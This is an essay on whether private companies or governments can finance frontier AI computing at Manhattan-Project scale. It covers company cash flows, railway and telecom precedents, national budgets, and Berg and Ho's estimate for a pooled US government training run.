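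OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the 2026 figure about 80 percent above an earlier forecast, which implies an overrun of $20 billion. OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion in a funding round that it has already scaled back and has had trouble closing. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive.

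In a July presentation, OpenAI forecast that computing and infrastructure would cost $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. If 2026 accounts for $50 billion, the other four years average about $200 billion a year, or 0.54 percent of projected American GDP. One company would exceed the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP for four years in a row. Stan reports that the presentation also included forecasts of $350 billion in revenue in 2030 and a cash shortfall of $278 billion over the five years.

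Outside investors and lenders would have to cover that shortfall. It is about three and a half times what Anthropic raised in a single share offering, but the economy could supply it, since it equals only 0.15 percent of American output a year. Investors' hesitation over OpenAI's $20 billion therefore reflects doubts about this company at this price. Those doubts are reasonable, since OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027 after two months without growth.

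Renting chips from partners such as Oracle reduces the cash OpenAI needs now. But the partners still have to finance the chips, and their ability to borrow depends on OpenAI's ability to pay the rent.

### How much the cloud companies can finance

The cloud companies have larger and steadier incomes, mostly from businesses that existed before the AI boom. Even so, three of the four largest investors had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning their capital expenditure exceeded the cash their businesses generated (*五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, "Five Tech Giants Report Results, Three With Negative Free Cash Flow", 2026).

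| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18.6 |
| Meta | −2.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | −9.1 |
| Amazon | −33.5 |
| All four | −26.1 |

Some of the shortfall had other causes. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of its own AI chips for sale. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the last twelve months, down 70 percent from a year before.

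Before capital expenditure, their businesses generated roughly $170 billion to $180 billion of cash in the quarter, or about $700 billion a year. That is five times the $137 billion it would take in 2026 to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of national output. Meta alone generated $32.8 billion, or $131 billion at an annual rate. A company like Meta could pay for a state-scale programme from the cash it generates if it gave up nearly all its other investment.

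The companies plan to spend more than their own income. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. If the cash from their businesses did not grow, they would have to find about $300 billion from savings, lenders or shareholders. That is close to 0.9 percent of American GDP, twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. If the cash grew by 20 percent, they would have to find about half as much. Amazon's managers told investors, "We can fund this plan."

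The credit rating agency S&P Global expects six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to invest more than $1.3 trillion in 2027 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). It forecasts more than $7 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2030, or about 3.3 percent of projected American GDP over those years, although part of the money will be spent abroad. It expects the six companies' combined free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029.

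Lenders have already become more cautious. In July S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, because of high AI spending and an uncertain path to profit. Bonds of some AI infrastructure companies fell in price during the autumn (财联社's *标普：科技巨头，还有大量未披露AI负债* (2026), "S&P: Tech Giants Have Many More Undisclosed AI Liabilities"). In December S&P said credit was unlikely to dry up in 2027, but weaker borrowers might pay more for it and lose access sooner (EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026)).

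Nobody knows exactly how much the companies owe. Mark Habib, S&P's analyst for the sector, thinks they have more AI-related liabilities than they have disclosed, mainly because they in effect guarantee the debts of data center builders and smaller AI firms. Jones (2026), in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*, also reports that Habib sees no need to change any ratings at present.

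The companies' commitments also depend on each other. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that have not started. Adding these to Anthropic's $895 billion would count some computing twice, because Google is one of Anthropic's suppliers. The total would also obscure the main risk, which is that weak sales at Anthropic or OpenAI would hurt the other companies too. The cloud companies would lose rent they are counting on to pay for the same data centers, and lenders would become more wary of all of them at once.

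Private finance therefore has no fixed ceiling near 0.4 percent of GDP, and companies have already spent several times that share. Their spending is limited by the revenue that investors expect. The two leading developers now have combined revenue of about $108 billion a year, from customers around the world. That revenue must grow several times over for the planned spending to pay off, and investors could change their minds long before the money runs out.

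### What happened to railways and telecoms

American railways show how large private investment can get. Spending on them is commonly said to have peaked at 6 percent of national output, around 1870. A rough calculation for a later boom, in 1887, gives 3 to 4 percent, not counting locomotives and carriages. Builders laid nearly 13,000 miles of track that year, at $30,000 to $40,000 a mile, when national output was about $13 billion. Even 3 percent is more than seven times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

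Private investors, many of them British, bought most of the railway shares and bonds, but governments also helped. Federal and state governments gave the companies around 180 million acres of land. The federal government also lent about $65 million in bonds for the lines to the Pacific, and the companies later repaid the loans. Before the Civil War, state and local governments had supplied perhaps a quarter of the capital. The railways are therefore evidence that private investors can supply several percent of output when governments help, and weaker evidence that they can do so alone.

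The booms ended badly for many investors. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed while trying to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific Railroad, and a long depression followed. In the crisis of the 1890s, courts put companies with about a quarter of the country's track into receivership, under temporary managers. Bankers then reorganised the companies under private ownership while the trains kept running. The federal government did take over the railways in December 1917, but it did so to move troops and supplies in wartime, and it returned them to their owners in 1920.

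The telecoms boom of the 1990s was smaller, peaking at about 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000, and relied less on public money. Congress opened the market to more competition in 1996, and companies then paid for new networks by selling shares and bonds. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $22 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million. The new owners could sell capacity cheaply because they had paid less than the cables cost to build.

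In both cases, investors lost heavily, building slowed for years, and other private owners bought the assets at a discount, but a lack of private money did not force the government to take over. If AI investment collapsed, the same could happen to data centers, and a developer with cash could then train models more cheaply.

A crash would leave plenty of cheap computing, but only for a few years. Railway embankments and glass fibre stay useful for decades, whereas Google expects its servers and networking equipment, which make up about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure, to last six years. After that, someone would have to start buying again. A government might want to step in at that point for military reasons, but it would be choosing to do so while companies could still return to the market.

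### What $120 billion a year would mean for other countries

Most governments draw on much smaller economies than the United States government does. The table below uses rounded 2026 estimates of GDP, converted at market exchange rates because countries pay for foreign chips at those rates. The American and Indian budgets cover only the central government.

| Country | GDP, trillions of dollars | $120 billion as a share of GDP | As a share of government spending | 1% of GDP, billions of dollars |
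|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32.7 | 0.4% | 2% | 327 |
| China | 20 | 0.6% | 3% | 200 |
| India | 4.3 | 3% | 20% | 43 |
| Britain | 4.2 | 3% | 6% | 42 |
| France | 3.5 | 3% | 6% | 35 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.3 | 9% | 34% | 13 |

China could afford the sum. It would take about the same share of Chinese output as the Soviet bomb programme probably took of Soviet output before its first test, and China is far richer than the Soviet Union was. Getting the best chips is a bigger difficulty than money, because American export controls restrict China's access to them and it can't immediately replace them by spending more at home.

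$120 billion a year is more than Britain or France spends on defence. Either government could borrow that much for a year or two, but sustaining the spending would require large tax rises or cuts to services that voters use. The Manhattan Project took about a seventh as large a share of American output as $120 billion would take of Britain's, and its cost was hidden inside a war budget.

India's economy is about as large as Britain's, but its central government collects and spends a much smaller share of it. Paying for frontier AI would take a fifth of the central budget, and India has far more urgent uses for the money. Construction and staff would be cheaper there, but that would help little because most of a data center's cost is equipment bought at world prices.

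Saudi Arabia could also draw on its sovereign wealth fund, which holds roughly $900 billion, nominally enough to pay for seven years. But much of that wealth is in domestic projects and companies that the fund could not sell quickly, and the government already runs a deficit. Buying shares in American developers would cost the country less than competing with them, but as a minority shareholder it would not control what they build.

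The last column shows which countries would drop out first if spending were limited to one percent of GDP. The Soviet Union spent about that share at the height of its nuclear buildup in the early 1950s, so spending that much would be demanding for a peacetime democracy. Under that limit, France could spend $35 billion a year, and Britain and India a little over $40 billion each. Anthropic's computing bill is already about $40 billion a year, and OpenAI's is $50 billion. Matching a leading developer's yearly budget is therefore already beyond France and Saudi Arabia, and at the edge of what Britain and India could do, unless they pool their spending with other countries.

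Meta's business generates enough cash to fund investment of up to about $130 billion a year, and Amazon is already investing $220 billion, more than 1 percent of China's GDP. Rising costs would therefore exclude almost every state except the United States and China before the largest companies. Unlike a company, a government that regards AI as vital to its security can keep paying without a profit. The amount Amazon can invest depends on what its shareholders expect to earn and could fall sharply within a year.

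## What a government programme could add

The United States government could afford to match the largest AI companies, and some people have proposed or predicted that it will try. But by late 2026, American companies were investing more in AI each year than the best-known calculation assumes for a government project. A government could still contribute, mainly by using its legal power to pool rival companies' computers, move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue, and override local permits.

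### Large proposals and small budgets

The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The Commission, which advises Congress, did not propose a budget. It asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a "DX rating", the highest priority for American defence orders, on items the AI industry needs. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others.

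The idea has since disappeared from the Commission's public list of priorities. The Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) keeps one of its ten key recommendations secret, saying only that it concerns technology competition with China, so the Commission may have repeated the proposal there. Radio Free Asia's summary of the 2026 recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) ("Annual Congressional Report on China Released"), mentions no AGI programme. It does mention a proposal to make companies that export advanced AI chips to China prove that the sales don't use up wafers, memory or packaging capacity the United States needs. That proposal addresses a shortage of parts, which more money would not quickly fix.

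In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading developers to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He doesn't think this requires literal nationalisation. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the developers.

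His argument depends more on security and control than on money. He thinks private companies cannot keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what may become the world's most powerful weapon. He expects the money to follow once officials are frightened, as it did in spring 2020, when Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks. A trillion dollars a year would be about 3 percent of GDP, compared with 0.42 percent for the Manhattan Project in its peak year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes funding on that scale as probably possible.

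Actual federal funding is far smaller. Agencies have committed just over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up research in 278 projects (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Even if they spent it all in one year, it would be 0.015 percent of GDP, or as much as OpenAI spends on computing every five weeks.

The $5 billion is also for using AI, not for training frontier models. Examples include drug discovery and longer-lasting building materials (Express Tribune, *US to spend $5b on health, construction research powered by AI*, 2026). In October the Energy Department announced another $159 million in project awards (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). That is roughly the full cost of one training run of 10^26 FLOP. Total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027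 (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026), so some of the $5 billion probably replaces other science spending.

### Berg and Ho's calculation

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated what the US government could achieve if it started a project that combined private companies' computing and invested a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The project could complete a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, they estimated. That was 500 times the largest run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, and about two years ahead of the trend. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

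The budget is $244 billion a year for three years. This is 0.8 percent of GDP, the same share as NASA's at the peak of Apollo and twice the Manhattan Project's.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on hardware | 80% of $244 billion | $195 billion |
| Three years of purchases, valued at 2025 chip performance | Performance per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year: 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 | $779 billion |
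| Maximum speed | 2.2×10^10 FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7×10^22 FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64×10^6 seconds | 1.5×10^29 FLOP |
| Utilisation | 40% | 5.9×10^28 FLOP |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Twice as fast as 16-bit | 1.2×10^29 FLOP |

Their second method, extrapolating Nvidia's sales to American companies, gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips. They say these could perform 3×10^29 FLOP in 100 days, which looks too high. With the utilisation and arithmetic in the table, those chips would perform 1.8×10^29 FLOP, which is close to their headline figure anyway.

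Any one of three changes would halve the result: a budget equal to the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent of national output, 20 percent utilisation, or a need for 16-bit arithmetic. With all three, the first method gives 1.5×10^28 FLOP, still almost 40 times Grok 3's training run.

The most important assumption is that every chip works on the same run, with none kept for experiments or customers. The timing is also optimistic, because a 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start in September, before the last of the third year's chips arrive.

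### The project would need more than 7.4 gigawatts

Berg and Ho's power estimate needs a bigger correction. An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, so 27 million of them would need 38 gigawatts including cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, which roughly halves the power needed. Berg and Ho then multiply by 0.4, because the chips reach only 40 percent of their maximum speed, and get 7.4 gigawatts.

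That last step is doubtful, because a chip waiting for data still uses much of its normal power, and the site must be able to supply all the chips under heavy load. Without that step, the requirement is 18.5 gigawatts.

Construction costs also suggest a higher figure. At Epoch AI's price of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, the three-year budget of $732 billion would build 24 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 will have $200 billion of hardware and need 9 gigawatts. At that ratio, Berg and Ho's $586 billion of hardware would need 26 gigawatts.

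Berg and Ho conclude that power would not be the main bottleneck, since companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. That would meet a demand of 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. They also suggest expanding a planned site in Texas or Pennsylvania with electricity from existing power plants. This would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 gigawatts, the shares would rise to about 10 and 29 percent, enough to affect other customers noticeably.

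The project could spread the run over several sites to avoid concentrating so much demand in one place, and Berg and Ho treat a single site as the worst case. But total demand would still be large. The seven American Stargate sites add up to about 7 gigawatts of IT power, and most of them will not be complete until late 2028.

### The money arrived without the giant run

AI investment inside the United States was about $155 billion in 2025 and should be about $330 billion in 2026. The total of $485 billion is almost exactly what Berg and Ho's project would have spent in two years. By the third quarter of 2026, investment was running at about $400 billion a year, well above the project's $244 billion. The result is not surprising, because Berg and Ho had noticed that their budget matched the trend in Nvidia's sales.

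Yet no company seems close to a training run of 10^29 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic has postponed until January will use 1.5×10^27 FLOP, less than 1 percent of what Berg and Ho thought possible by the end of 2027.

The money exists but is divided between competing companies, each of which uses most of its chips for customers and experiments. Developers have also found cheaper ways to improve their models. In Berg and Ho's first calculation, 100 days' use of the chips accounts for only about $40 billion of the hardware's price, less than OpenAI's computing bill for 2026. Getting the equivalent of 17 million H100s to work on one job would be harder than finding the money.

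This greatly weakens the case for a federal construction budget. Spending $244 billion a year would take about 3.4 percent of the federal budget, nearly ten times NASA's share, and much of it would pay for data centers that companies are building anyway. The computing power would also come late. A project that began in January 2027 and spent at that rate until September could perform about 3×10^28 FLOP by the end of the year, even if every chip arrived and started running immediately. Reaching 2×10^29 FLOP would still require chips that companies already own.

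Public money would be more useful for things that private customers won't pay for, such as military systems or protection against foreign intelligence services. It could also keep research going if investors lost confidence. Neither purpose clearly requires 0.8 percent of GDP a year while private investment continues.

### Pooling rivals' computers

A government project would have to rely on companies' computers. Epoch AI found that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, because companies added capacity much faster than governments and universities did.

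Competition law makes it hard for rivals to combine their operations, but a government can permit or require it. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even if it built nothing new. They think this alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

That estimate may be slightly high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together probably had less than half. Pooling the five companies' computing power would therefore give OpenAI's researchers at most 3.3 to 5 times what they had. Taking chips from the cloud companies' other customers would add more.

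Using all the pooled chips for a single training run would have a larger effect. A frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so a run that used all five developers' chips could be up to 20 times as large. At the rate training runs were then growing, they would otherwise take about two years to reach that size.

But ChatGPT and Claude would have to shut down during the pooled run. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year, so in 100 days they would lose about $30 billion in revenue from customers, and the government would probably have to compensate them.

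The government may also lack the legal power to take the chips. Berg and Ho rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry in the interest of national defence. The Act still lets the government set priorities and allocate scarce supplies, and it gives companies that cooperate under an approved agreement some protection from antitrust suits. But its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. Without the companies' consent, the government would have to ask Congress for a new law or stretch its allocation power, a move the companies would surely challenge in court.

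### Priority and permits

Priority for equipment is easier to arrange. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked the Act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and that the Manhattan Project used a similar "AAA" priority. A DX rating could move an AI project ahead of other buyers of transformers and gas turbines. This would help most with power, because generation is a small part of the budget. Berg and Ho estimate that generating 7.4 gigawatts would cost about $8 billion. At the same unit cost, 18.5 gigawatts would cost $20 billion, less than 3 percent of the budget.

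A rating determines who gets the equipment first but does not increase production, so a hospital or an ordinary utility may have to wait longer. If the whole AI industry gets the rating, as the Commission proposed, it does not determine which AI company goes first. American law also cannot compel a Taiwanese factory to put American orders first.

Overriding permit requirements would save less time at sites that already have local support. The largest private data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by building their own gas plants. Federal authority would matter more in places like Lordstown, Ohio, which has banned future data centers, or in Texas if the incoming governor pauses permits. Congress could override such decisions by law, or the government could build on federal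 land.

Overriding local opposition to data centers is becoming politically harder. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily in their decision (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lawmakers are preparing to investigate AI companies, data centers and the industry's ties to the White House. A programme that forced data centers on unwilling towns would need a much stronger justification than faster construction.

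### Experiments, prices, war and competition

Berg and Ho acknowledge that even with more money, some steps must still happen in order, such as testing new methods on smaller models before a full run. GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than OpenAI expected, and a 500-fold increase in scale would bring many more surprises. A pooled project would have plenty of computing for experiments, since a 100-day run would occupy its chips for only 27 percent of a year. But the experiments have to come before the run, when many of the chips will not have arrived.

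Higher chip prices are a problem only if the government adds its money to what companies already spend. Suppose manufacturers could not increase production for a year, and the government added $244 billion to the companies' $400 billion. Prices would rise by about 60 percent, and the government would get 38 percent of the equipment, all of which the companies would otherwise have bought. In practice, production would increase somewhat. A project that replaced the companies as the main buyer could also bargain for lower prices, because Nvidia's gross profit makes up more than a quarter of a data center's cost.

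War is a more serious objection, because the emergency most likely to start such a project could also cut off its supplies. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and the Commission warned in 2025 that Chinese forces could turn an exercise into a blockade or invasion with almost no notice, though it saw no sign of an imminent attack. Berg and Ho point out in reply that a war would also give the government more reason to push hard, but that would not replace the missing chips. A wartime project would have to use the chips already in the country, so the power to pool them would matter far more than a large budget.

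Merging the developers would also end the competition between them. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes political control of AI and points out that every major technological revolution brings similar demands. The experience of 2026 gives this objection some support, because much of the recent progress came from better methods, and separate companies can try several methods at once without anyone having to choose between them.

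A single project could keep rival teams, as Groves did with his uranium and plutonium plants and the Soviet Union did with its diffusion machines. But both programmes had a clear goal, and their managers could tell which method was producing bomb material. An AI project would have a vaguer goal, and its managers would find it harder to justify giving chips to a team whose approach they thought was wrong. They would also lose the information that customers provide by choosing between products.

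### Funder, customer, coordinator or owner

In the Manhattan Project the US government paid for the plants, owned them, coordinated the contractors and was the only customer. An AI programme could separate these roles.

The most visible discussion in 2026 has been about ownership. In June President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. A month later Moon described a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a 5 percent stake in each leading company (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

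These plans would give the public a share of the profits, but they would not pay for any chips, and a 5 percent shareholder could not order a company to pool its computers with a rival's. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for full public ownership, which would give the government control but also make it responsible for the companies' spending. A government that bought Anthropic would take on its $895 billion of spending commitments.

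The government is more likely to enter as a customer and coordinator. The Commission's proposal would do both through multiyear purchase contracts with companies and priority ratings to speed up their supplies. Aschenbrenner describes a similar arrangement in his comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The companies would keep raising most of the money, and the government would pay for the secure or military work that only it wanted.

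A security emergency could push the government from coordinating companies to commanding them, and it would then probably have to compensate them for lost business. The government would become the main funder only if private investment collapsed while officials still considered frontier AI essential. In that case it could start by buying or renting existing data centers, probably at a discount.
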